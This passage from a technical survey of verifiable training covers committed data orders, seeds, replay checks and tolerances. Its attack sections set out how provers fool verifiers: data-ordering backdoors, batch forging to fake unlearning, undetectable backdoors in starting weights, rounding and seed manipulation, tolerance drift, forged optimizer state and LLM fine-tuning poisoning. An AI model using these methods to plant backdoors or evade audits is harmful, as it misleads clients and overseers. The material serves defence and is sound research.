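The prover signs the schedule amendment and has a notary or public registry date it before running any step under the new schedule. The next boundary record includes the amendment's hash. The verifier applies the old schedule up to the boundary named in the amendment and the new one afterwards. If the whole training state carries over, the composition argument still holds, with one step function before the boundary and another after it.

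Developers who don't know in advance how long a run will last can declare a constant-learning-rate phase with a maximum number of steps and specify the decay later by amendment. LLM-jp-4's developers similarly treated the step limits in their configuration files only as upper bounds, and branched off a decay whenever they needed a finished model.

A dated amendment doesn't rule out that the prover tried several extensions in private and picked the best. Requiring dated boundary records at the pace of the declared hardware makes this harder, because the private runs would need additional machines. If a client specified the original program, the client should sign the amendment too, since otherwise the provider could change what it promised to do without the client's agreement.

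## Data order and random seeds

A prover has far more options at each step when choosing the batch than when choosing the learning rate, which is a single number. In *zkUnlearner*, a scheme for proving that a trainer has retrained a model without someone's data, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that 1,023 examples yield about 3 × 10²³ different batches of ten. Dropout, rounding and other random operations add further choices, but a few short values in the boundary record can remove all these choices.

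### Committing to an order without listing it

The program could publish the order of examples as a list, but for a billion training sequences each epoch's list would take about 4 gigabytes. A rule is much shorter. It needs the dataset root, which gives every example a fixed index, a key K, and the data position q, which is the number of examples drawn since the run began. For a dataset of N examples, the epoch e and the place p within it are

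e = ⌊q / N⌋ and p = q mod N

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The next example is the one with index π_{K,e}(p). The function π_{K,e} is a keyed permutation, which rearranges the numbers from 0 to N − 1 in a way that depends on the key and the epoch.

Suppose a dataset has ten examples and the rule for this epoch is π(p) = (3p + 4) mod 10. The order is then 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1. With batches of two, the fourth batch covers positions 6 and 7. A verifier computes π(6) = 2 and π(7) = 5 and fetches those two examples without computing the rest of the order.

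Real training needs a less regular rule, such as a Feistel network. The trainer writes the position in binary, splits it into halves L and R, and replaces them with R and L ⊕ F_K(e, R). F_K is a keyed hash function, and ⊕ flips the bits of L wherever the hash has a one. After several rounds of this, the order looks random. Anyone with the key can undo each round, so two positions never lead to the same example. If the result is N or more, the trainer applies the network again until the result is below N.

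The program must also handle the case where N is not a multiple of the batch size. Some data loaders drop the leftover examples, while others fill the last batch from the next epoch, as the formulas above do.

### Packing and mixtures

Language-model trainers usually pack documents, which means joining them and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. Suppose a sequence holds 8 tokens (short pieces of text) and the first two documents have 5 and 6 tokens. The first sequence contains all of document 1 and the first three tokens of document 2. If a segment ends there and the record gives document 3 as the next one, the resumed run skips the last three tokens of document 2. If the record gives document 2, the run repeats its first three tokens. Either error shifts the start of every later sequence.

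The record can store a token offset along with the document number. Some loaders fill several sequences at once to waste less space, and their records must also include the half-filled sequences. It is simpler to pack the data once before training, build the dataset root over the finished sequences and permute those. The verifier then checks the packing once, and a single number can record the position.

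Mixture weights set the share of each source in the training data, for example 70% web text, 20% code and 10% mathematics. If the trainer draws the source of each sequence at random, the first 1,000 sequences contain 700 from the web on average, typically give or take about 14. The record should therefore store the position in each source, so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat all the draws. This is unnecessary if every block of ten sequences contains seven from the web, two of code and one of mathematics, in a keyed order, because the global position then determines all three counts.

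Small sources run out sooner, so each source needs its own epoch number and permutation. If the sampling weights change during the run, the program should include their schedule, and if they depend on measured losses, the training state should include those losses.

### Reading ahead and changing machines

Helper processes usually prepare batches in advance. With four helpers that each stay two batches ahead, the loader may have read eight batches that the model has not yet trained on. If the checkpoint stores the loader's position, the resumed run skips those eight. With a boundary every 100 steps and a reload at each one, the run would skip about 7% of the data. The record should store the position after the last batch that the trainer used.

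The number of machines affects which examples are in each batch when each machine has its own part of the data. Suppose eight machines each shuffle an eighth of the dataset and contribute to every batch. If the run resumes on 16, the parts change, and so do the batches. To avoid this, the program can define each batch of B examples as positions q to q + B − 1 in one order for the whole dataset, then divide the batch among the machines. The batch is then the same on any number of machines, although adding the gradients in a different order may still change the last digits of the result.

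Existing software leaves much of this to the user. *Restartable Dataloaders*, a documentation page from the AI chip maker Cerebras, describes four functions for the programmer to write. They capture each worker's state, merge the states for the checkpoint, split the merged state again and load it. The splitting function is useful when the number of workers has changed, but the programmer decides what it keeps. In the sample code, which only illustrates the format, it passes on just the sum of two workers' step counts. A real loader built this way could not return each worker to its place, because workers at steps 10 and 10 have the same sum as workers at steps 12 and 8.

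Cerebras' *Deterministically restart a dataloader* describes a simpler feature, which needs a single worker and saves the loader's state with each weight checkpoint. To restart from an earlier step, the user edits a number in a file. A dishonest trainer could edit the file too, so the segment check must take the loader's position from the boundary record.

### Resuming at the start of an epoch

A loader that doesn't save its position will usually restart the epoch when the run resumes. In the ten-example dataset, suppose the run stops after three batches of two, with examples 2, 5, 8 and 1 left. If the loader restarts the epoch, the last two batches contain examples 4, 7, 0 and 3 instead. The model has trained twice on those four, once on 6 and 9, and never on 2, 5, 8 or 1. The step count is still correct, and every example comes from the committed dataset.

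Cerebras warns that repeated examples can lead a model to memorize them and perform worse. Reshuffling at every restart spreads the repetition more evenly but still leaves some examples unused. If a trainer cut one epoch into ten equal segments and reshuffled the whole dataset before each segment, the run would miss about 35% of the examples (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A dishonest prover can deliberately restart the data order at each segment. If all ten segments start at position zero of the same order, the run uses the first tenth of the dataset ten times and never uses the rest. A prover who also picks the key can search for one that puts favourable examples in that tenth.

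### Why membership is not enough

If the key is public, anyone can compute which examples belong in each batch. To hide this, a prover can keep the indices secret and prove in zero knowledge that every example used is in the committed dataset. This proof rules out undeclared data, but a prover could still pass after using the same 1,000 examples throughout the run.

A further proof can establish coverage, meaning that each epoch uses every example exactly once. Let a_1 to a_N be the hidden indices. After the prover has committed to them, the verifier picks a random number x from a very large finite field, and the prover proves that

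(x − a_1)(x − a_2) … (x − a_N) = x(x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − N + 1)

If an index is missing or repeated, the two sides are different polynomials and agree for at most N values of x, so a false claim almost never passes. But the product is the same in any order, so the prover can still choose the order of the examples. To prevent this, the proof must also compute each index from the key and the position. Akgül and colleagues' sampler, described in a later section, must meet the same requirement.

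| What the check establishes | Undeclared data | Repeats and omissions | A chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example is in the dataset | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Every example also appears once per epoch | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| Every index follows from the key and position | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out if the prover could not choose the key |

### What control of the order can do

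Data order matters because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. For example, a weight might start at 0.5 and be trained on 100 examples, half with target 0 and half with target 1, with each step moving it a tenth of the way to that example's target. In a random order, the weight typically ends about 0.1 away from 0.5. It ends at 0.995 if all the examples with target 0 come first, and at 0.005 if they all come last.

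Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this effect against neural networks. Their attacker controls only the software or hardware that feeds data to training, cannot see the model and has no prior knowledge of the data. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the batches on unchanged, copies the examples and trains a small substitute model on them. After that, the attacker sorts the data by the substitute's loss and presents the low-loss examples first, the high-loss examples first, or examples from each end alternately.

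In one version of the attack, the attacker moves only whole batches. In another, the attacker also moves examples between batches, so that a batch may contain only hard ones. Both versions use every example once per epoch. Shumailov and colleagues tested them on two image datasets, with 10 and 100 classes, and on a collection of news articles. These are the test accuracies for batches of 32, with ranges across four sorting patterns:

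| Dataset | Random order | Whole batches moved | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (text) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the damage because it gives each model's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still collecting data. Afterwards the image models did little better than guessing. Moving whole batches was much less effective when their contents changed from epoch to epoch. With new batches and new image augmentations in every epoch, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of normal. But after a single epoch of reordered batches at epoch 10, one model was still 3 points behind at epoch 100.

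Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without altering any example. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a pattern laid over an image, is present. The attacker computed the gradient that images with the trigger would produce, sampled 300 batches of ordinary images and gave the model the one whose gradient was closest. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32, the trigger worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model and 56% when the attacker could not, compared with about 10% for a normal model. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Another trigger, made of white lines, worked on only 34% of images even when the attacker could see the model.

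These backdoors came from the selection of examples as well as their order, since the chosen batches repeat some examples and leave out others. A coverage check would detect the repeats and omissions, but it would accept the sorted orders in the table.

Evidence on large language models is less direct. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments that created a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing poisoned examples into its fine-tuning data. The backdoor was strongest when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the run rather than all placed at the beginning or end. Further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced its success rate to near zero. A prover who controls the order could therefore strengthen or weaken a backdoor whose examples are already in the committed data, which is easier than creating one by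 reordering clean data.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes a newer test of pure reordering, on a classifier with 60,000 training examples. The attacker chose which examples came first. Accuracy was below normal by the fourth epoch in all four conditions, but the drops were modest and the model kept learning. Language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so an attacker who needs a full epoch to collect examples would be too late. A prover has the data from the start, so it doesn't face this limit.

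A program can also declare a harmful order openly. In curriculum learning, trainers present easy examples before hard ones, which resembles one of the sorted orders in the attack. A commitment only holds the prover to the declared rule, so the verifier still has to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

### Steering a model to chosen weights

Damaging a model is much easier than steering it to one particular set of weights. Fang and colleagues found that no update on a single training example moved an attacker's model closer to a stolen one. This held both for a new model and for one already trained for 200 epochs on labels from the stolen model.

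Honest runs don't converge on the same weights. ResNet-20 models that differed only in their random starting weights and data sampling ended about 71.5 apart on average, farther than a typical trained model was from zero (55.5).

This is good evidence that simple reordering fails, but a batch can move the weights closer to the target even when none of its examples would do so alone. Suppose the target lies 10 units east of the current weights. One example moves the weights 0.01 east and 1 north, and another moves them 0.01 east and 1 south. Either step alone leaves them 10.04 units from the target, but the average of the two leaves them 9.99 units away. The experiment also covered only one step at a time, so it doesn't rule out routes that first lead away from the target.

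### Forged batches

A prover can also keep the real weights and lie about which data produced them. Suppose a developer has to remove one person's record from a model and has a log of the original run with the weights before and after each step. For every step that used the record, the developer searches for a batch without that record that gives almost the same update, and enters that batch in the log instead. If the verifier's tolerance is wide enough, the altered log passes even though the model has not changed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

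Forging works because a batch's gradient is an average. The averages of two random batches of b examples typically differ by an amount proportional to 1/√b, so large batches are easier to imitate. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, forging almost certainly becomes possible once batches are large enough. Their attack draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose update is closest to the real one. On LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 gave forged updates within about 10⁻⁶ of the real ones. Even when the attacker could draw on only a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

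The forging algorithm in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) chooses augmentations as well as examples. If each of the 100 images in a batch may be mirrored or not, the batch has 2¹⁰⁰ variants. A forger can therefore still choose among many variants when a record fixes the batch but not the augmentation seed.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with the differences between honest replays. For LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic, honest replays on the same GPU differed by about 10⁻⁸. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in 32-bit and FP16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier with a well-chosen tolerance would catch these forgeries.

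Replacing one example out of 100 in bfloat16 was much harder to detect, because the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training. This matters for language models because they often train in bfloat16 with large batches. Examples with a low loss were the easiest to replace undetected, since their gradients are small.

Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues summarize, would accept no error, and proved that existing attacks can't meet this standard. Suliman and colleagues reply that the verifier often lacks the original hardware. With deterministic settings, their replays matched exactly on the same GPU but differed by about 10⁻⁶ between two GPU models, which is as large as the error of Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries.

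A developer who can choose the batches and is willing to train again could imitate the original run without the record and still pass exact replay. At each step, the developer could train on whichever batch without the record brings the new run closest to the original. Every step would be genuine, so even a verifier who requires identical bits would accept it. Small errors might build up, but the developer could try to choose later batches that correct them. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that verified computation alone does not prevent a trainer from computing with forged batches.

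Deriving the data order from a key removes the trainer's choice of batches. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of the dataset of about 1,000 examples, the trainer has 103 batches of ten per epoch instead of 3 × 10²³, and the key determines all of them. Near-duplicates remain a problem, because honest training on a record almost identical to the removed one has almost the same effect as training on the removed record itself. Wang and colleagues propose that the trainer prove how far each example's gradient is from that of the removed record, so that a verifier can flag close matches. They leave open what to do with the matches, because deleting them could violate the rights of the people who supplied the data.

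### Other random numbers

The data order is only one use of random numbers in training.

| Use | When the trainer draws | What a prover gains by choosing the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | once | can hide a backdoor or pick a lucky start |
| Dropout | every step | decides which parts of the network learn from which examples |
| Augmentation | for each example | has more candidates for a forged batch |
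| Stochastic rounding | for each weight at every step | can push weights up or down |
| Privacy noise | for each weight at every step | can omit the noise or steer with it |

Stochastic rounding gives a prover fine control over the weights if its seed is uncommitted. It rounds a value up or down at random, with the nearer result more likely. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. If a weight starts at 1 and receives updates of 0.0001, half upwards and half downwards, it stays near 1 on average in an honest run. A prover who controls the rounding can round up every time, so each upward update moves the weight by 0.0078 and each downward update leaves it in place. The weight then reaches 2 after about 256 steps. The prover can do this separately for every weight, so an uncommitted rounding seed can be nearly as dangerous as uncommitted optimizer moments.

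The key that generates privacy noise must also be secret. Differentially private training limits each example's effect on the gradient and adds random noise to hide what remains. If the key were public, anyone with the successive weights could subtract the noise and remove the protection. If the prover chose the key, the noise might not be random. The prover can commit to a secret number s before a public random value R appears, then hash the two together to obtain the key. This keeps the key secret from outsiders, who don't know s, and prevents the prover from choosing it, since s was fixed before R was known.

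Counter-based generators, whose whole state is a key and a counter, make all these numbers easier to check because a verifier can jump to any point without producing the earlier numbers. The program should build the counter from the step, the purpose and the index of the example or weight, instead of counting draws. The dropout mask for a given example at step 5,000 is then the same on eight GPUs as on sixteen, and dropout never shares numbers with augmentation. The counter must use the global step, because if the step restarted at every segment boundary, each 100-step segment would use the same dropout numbers as the one before it.

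### Searching for a good seed

A prover who may choose the seed can try many and report only the best result. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 tries is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. For a benchmark whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 1,000 tries scores on average about 1.6 points above the mean. Some of this gain is luck on that particular test and would disappear on another.

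A prover who can pick a new seed at each segment boundary can search for a good result with far less computation than a thousand full runs would take. Suppose the prover splits a run into 810 segments, as in OPEN-1B, tries ten seeds for each and keeps the best. This takes about ten times the computation of a single run. If segments vary independently and their effects add up, the total gain is 1.54 · √810, or about 44 standard deviations of a whole run's result. The real gain would be much smaller, because later training undoes many early differences, but even a tenth of it would exceed the gain from 1,000 complete runs.

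### Backdoors in the starting weights

Random numbers can carry a backdoor even when the data and every training step are honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple kind of network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. Each unit in the first layer computes cos(2π(w · x + b)) for an input x, where w should come from a normal distribution.

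The malicious trainer draws w from a different distribution, chosen so that, for a secret vector s, w · s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips its sign and reverses the model's output. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without s can efficiently distinguish the two distributions, even with full access to the weights and data. A replay from the committed starting weights would not reveal the substitution.

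The proof does not cover modern language models, but it shows that inspecting the starting weights is not a general defence. Requiring the trainer to generate those weights from a short seed with a declared generator is a much stronger defence, because the trainer would have to find a seed whose output has the hidden structure. The trainer could still search for a merely favourable seed, so someone else should supply the randomness.

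### Drawing the key after the commitments

The remedy is to let nobody know the key until the prover has fixed everything it could be used to exploit:

1. The prover publishes commitments to the program, the dataset and, for fine-tuning, the starting weights. If training needs private noise, the prover also commits to the secret number s.
2. A public source then produces a random value R. This can be a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. If only one client needs convincing, the client can supply R.
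3. Everyone computes K = H(R ‖ C), where H is a hash function and C is the hash of all the commitments.
4. The program derives a separate key for each purpose by hashing K with a label such as "dropout" or "data order".

The commitments have to be made before the shuffle is known, because a known shuffle is easy to exploit. *Fun-tuning* (2025) describes an attack on a commercial fine-tuning service that shuffled all training sets of the same size in the same way. The attackers recovered the approximate order with specially made examples and reused it in later requests. A prover who knows the permutation before fixing the dataset can arrange the examples so that the shuffle puts them in any desired order. A conventional seed such as OPEN-1B's 42 leaves little room for a seed search, but it doesn't prevent the prover from arranging the examples this way.

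Wang and colleagues generate their batches with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute its outputs, but anyone can check a proof that an output is correct. The trainer must commit to the key before learning the function's input, or it could try many keys. Wang and colleagues let the trainer generate the random values at any time before retraining, which is risky if the trainer can still change the dataset. They also convert each random value r to an index with r mod (N − 1), which gives only N − 1 different results, so one example would never appear. They should use r mod N instead.

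A prover could still register the same program many times with trivial changes, such as an extra space, and get a new key each time. To find the best key, the prover would have to train with each one, at least for a while. The registry should make every registration public, including those the prover abandons, so that a verifier can see how many attempts preceded the final run.

When a segment continues the previous one, the key stays the same and the counters continue from the last record. At a fresh start, the program can hash the old key with the boundary's number to get a new key, so the prover has nothing to choose. If an amendment adds data partway through a run, the prover should commit to the new data before a new public value determines its order.

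## Checking segments by running them again

Replay is simplest when the prover's and verifier's computers produce identical bits, because the verifier then only has to compare two hashes. Computers with different hardware rarely produce identical bits, even when the prover is honest.

### Why honest replays differ

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives a real example with three numbers that add up to about 23.38. After 32-bit addition and rounding to 16 bits, one order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

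A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. GPU models have different numbers of cores, so software divides the work differently on each. Memory delays can also change which partial sum arrives first.

Random numbers can differ between GPUs too, even with the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues generated lists of random integers in PyTorch on five types of GPU, and the lists were identical only up to 40,960 entries. The oldest GPU's list differed with one more entry, and another's differed at 69,633. They solved this by generating large dropout masks in pieces of at most 40,960 entries.

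These small differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 from the same starting weights with the same batches, and measured the gap between the two runs as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was about 0.1% when they replayed a single step and 95.5% when they replayed all 200 epochs. Deterministic settings reduced the 200-epoch gap to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They decided against hashing the weights because even a tiny error changes the hash.

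### Making the arithmetic identical

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by computing in 64 bits and rounding each layer's output to 32. GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding discards. This method fails when a value lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. If the rounding were to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2 while another gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounds values near a midpoint, and the auditor uses the log to round them the same way.

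With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. On GPT-2, a step took the trainer 11 seconds instead of 8, and the auditor 13.5. The compressed log took about 18 megabytes per step. At that rate, a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would need about 1.5 terabytes, even though GPT-2 is less than a tenth of OPEN-1B's size. The auditor needed about 21 of the roughly 92 million log entries per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

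The log also gives a dishonest trainer some control over the result. If n values lie close enough to a midpoint for the GPUs to round them differently, the trainer can choose among 2^n sets of rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because n is small and because models trained on different GPUs ended only 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models trained with different data orders. Jia and colleagues saw a much larger effect from rounding, so the second reason may not hold for every run.

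A more serious weakness of the published correction rule is that the auditor follows the logged direction whenever it contradicts the auditor's own rounding, without checking that the value is near a midpoint. A trainer could therefore log a false direction for any of the 92 million values, not just the 21 whose rounding is unclear. Each false entry moves a value by only one unit in its last 32-bit digit, but the trainer can choose the direction every time. To prevent this, the auditor should reject any logged direction that contradicts its own rounding when the value is outside the narrow zone where GPUs are known to disagree.

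Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead fix the order of every addition. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a separate long sum. Their software library, RepOps, computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order. It needs no log, but it makes training slower:

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
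|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training a Llama model (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training the same Llama model | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model with LoRA (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The slowdown is greater for small models because their matrices allow less parallel work. RepOps also requires 32-bit arithmetic and a single GPU, so it can't yet reproduce most large runs. OPEN-1B's run shows that identical results are possible on many GPUs, though this also slows training.

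### Finding the disputed step

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree can use hashes to find the first step where their runs differ. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to at least two provers. If they return different models, a referee with little computing power decides between them.

Each prover first sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, and the provers rerun the stretch just before it with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step. Four rounds are enough for a run as long as OPEN-1B's, and the reruns add about 5% to each prover's work (1/20 + 1/400 + …). The referee then compares the two provers' records of every operation in that step and recomputes at most one operation.

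A checkpoint's hash covers every array of numbers that entered or left an operation in the preceding step, including the optimizer state, so the referee can expose forged optimizer moments without repeating any training. Suppose one prover starts a step with moments that differ from those in the checkpoint both provers agreed on. The referee asks for a Merkle proof that the moments belong to that checkpoint, and only the honest prover can supply one.

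Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take a few hundred gigabytes, counting only the weights. A prover who uses Adam also needs the moments to rerun a stretch of training, which triples the total to about 1.9 terabytes. Hashing one checkpoint with its moments takes about 15 seconds. The client pays for the training at least twice. The referee finds the right answer only if at least one prover is honest, because if all of them agree on the same false result, there is no dispute to resolve.

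### How tolerances add up

A verifier who can't reproduce a segment bit for bit can accept an end state that falls within a tolerance, δ. Jia and colleagues require δ to be larger than any honest replay error and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Each check then looks strict, but a dishonest prover can deviate by up to δ at every segment boundary.

The prover trains a segment honestly, moves the weights by δ in a chosen direction, and commits to the result. The verifier's replay ends within δ of the committed weights, so the segment passes. The next replay starts from the displaced weights, so the first displacement doesn't count against the prover a second time. If each segment multiplies existing displacements by a factor L, then after K segments the total can reach

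δ · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

If training neither amplifies nor shrinks displacements, L is 1 and the total is K · δ. If L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10δ. A neural network has no single L, because training amplifies displacements in some directions and shrinks them in others.

For ResNet-20, a tolerance equal to the single-step replay error would be about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. With L = 1 and a check at every step, a prover could cover that whole distance in 1,000 of the run's 78,000 steps. With one boundary per epoch, or 200 in total, a tolerance of 0.5% would let the prover do the same. Replaying the whole run and comparing the final weights wouldn't expose the drift, because honest repeats also end far apart. Fang and colleagues exploited the same tolerance by placing fake checkpoints along a straight line.

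Longer segments need a larger tolerance because honest errors have more time to grow. *OVIG* reports a direct test of the consequences. The attacker added a small push towards a wrong answer to each update, as strong as a distance tolerance would allow, and tried to change 100 chosen predictions. These are the shares that changed:

| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
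|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker chose predictions that the model had barely got right, so these figures show how easily borderline answers change. They don't show that the attacker could turn the model into any other model.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between weights. An auditor replays an interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once at the replayed weights and once at the committed ones. The auditor takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight and compares the smallest, typical and largest differences with limits based on honest runs on ten types of GPU. This check limits even the largest difference, whereas a single overall distance could hide a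 large change in a few weights. The limits used in the attack tests are three times the largest values seen in honest runs.

The designers tested the check on a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. It wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps without the factor of three and at most 1.1% with it. The 1.1% rate occurred when they set the limits using a mathematics dataset and applied them to general instructions. The check caught every interval in which the provider had dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used 16-bit arithmetic or altered the inputs.

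The gradient check also prevented the attack from changing any of the chosen predictions, at every segment length. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the chosen predictions for Qwen3-4B in 100 steps. With the gradient check, the median push over those 100 steps was about 1/70,000 of what was needed to change a prediction. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, changing the median prediction would take about seven million steps. The gradient check therefore leaves an attacker much less room than a distance tolerance does, although an attacker with a different aim might use that room more efficiently.

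In SciCheck, the tolerance is relative to how far the weights moved. If a segment starts at w, the replay ends at ŵ and the prover committed to w′, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance. The verifier replays segments of their own training run and sets the limit at ten times the largest error. For a small image classifier whose GPU operations weren't reproducible, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a prover may miss the correct end point by 84% of the distance the segment covered. In one test, a segment with only 35 of its 50 steps computed had an error of 0.58 and passed, because the limit in that case was 0.65.

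### What each record fixes

Even an exact replay can't verify a starting state that the prover was free to invent. Jia and colleagues argue that segments can be checked separately because training is a Markov process, meaning the next state depends only on the current one. They define the state as the weights plus hyperparameters such as the learning rate, prove the property for plain stochastic gradient descent, and state that it follows for other gradient methods.

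With momentum, the property holds only if the state also includes the momentum buffer. Their algorithm doesn't save it, so a verifier has to start the replay with an empty buffer or accept one from the prover. If the gradient is steady and the momentum factor is 0.9, a 12-step replay with an empty buffer moves the weights only 46% as far as the original run did, so an honest prover would fail any reasonable tolerance. Over a full epoch of 390 steps, the replay covers 98% of the distance. Longer segments therefore make the omission less noticeable, but they need looser tolerances. If the verifier accepts the prover's buffer instead, the prover can again choose the moments freely, as described earlier.

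For the first state, Jia and colleagues require either an earlier proof or a statistical test that the weights fit the declared random distribution. The test is sensitive enough that ResNet-20 failed it after about seven training steps. But it checks only the distribution of the weights, so a prover could still search for a favourable seed.

Srivastava and colleagues' record also covers only the weights, rounded to the precision the client ordered. This is enough while the auditor replays the whole run from the start, because the auditor then computes the optimizer's moments independently. But if the auditor finds a mismatch, a judge has to rerun the stretch after the last matching checkpoint. The trainer and the auditor can each give the judge different moments, and different digits beyond the rounding, that fit the same hash, and the judge can't tell whose are genuine. Hashing the complete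 state in full precision would solve this.

In *OVIG*, the provider commits to the weights and optimizer state together at each endpoint. The same commitment ends one interval and starts the next, so no separate check is needed to link them. The protocol checks that the first weights match the declared model and the last weights match the returned model, but nothing constrains the initial optimizer state. A provider using AdamW could commit to invented moments before the first step, and an auditor who opened the first interval would load them. Requiring those moments to be zero would prevent this.

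The protocol also requires the replayed and committed optimizer states to be consistent, but doesn't define "consistent". A loose definition would let the provider manipulate updates. For example, if the true v for a weight is 10⁻⁸ and the test allows an error of 10⁻⁶, the provider can raise v about a hundredfold and shrink the next update about tenfold. Comparing gradients at the boundary wouldn't reveal this, because they depend on the weights and not on the moments. The designers place attacks on the optimizer state out of scope, and they measured the protocol's overhead with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such state.

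Nguyen and colleagues could close the gap described earlier in SciCheck's record by committing to the complete end state of each segment and starting the next segment from that state.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different use of saved checkpoints in 2023. As *OVIG*'s appendix describes it, the prover supplies a training transcript, and the verifier tests whether the model has begun to memorize the data it supposedly just saw. For each training example, the verifier calculates how far the loss is below the average loss on held-out examples, and how much this gap grew during the segment. The segment fails if the gap grew unusually little for too many of the claimed examples.

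This score depends only on the weights and the data, so it can't directly verify the moments. In *OVIG*'s test, a version of it did nothing to stop the attack on chosen predictions, which still changed 86% of them, but that test used only the score, not the whole protocol. Srivastava and colleagues note that the method withstands several known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it works only for supervised learning, and it assumes models briefly overfit to recent data, which may not always happen.

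| Scheme | What the record fixes at a boundary | What fixes the first state | How it handles rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | weights | a statistical test or an earlier proof, for the weights only | distance tolerance |
| Srivastava and colleagues | rounded weights | the auditor starts from the shared seed | rounding log |
| Arun and colleagues | weights and optimizer state | all provers start from one agreed checkpoint | fixed order of additions |
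| *OVIG* | weights and optimizer state | the declared model, for the weights only | limits on gradient differences |
| Nguyen and colleagues | weights, optimizer and augmentation state at the start; weights at the end | no check described | tolerance relative to movement |

### What random spot-checks can catch

Most verifiers replay only a random sample of segments. If the prover fabricated a share s of the segments, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − s. The probability that k draws all miss is therefore at most

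(1 − s)^k

A verifier who picks segments at random needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of catching a prover who fabricated 10% of the run, since the chance that every draw misses is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. If the prover fabricated only 1%, the verifier needs 299 draws. The chance of missing is slightly lower if the verifier never draws the same segment twice.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In their scheme, a scientist posts the planned procedure to a public ledger, trains the model and commits to its checkpoints. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan, compares gradient statistics between the two runs, and replays ten 50-step segments of the first scientist's run.

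The full procedure rejected every run in which the scientist had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the image classifier and none for the other two networks. Fabricated runs were harder to catch. For these, the scientist stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics. The gradient statistics were almost useless against this, but the replays worked about as well as the formula predicts:

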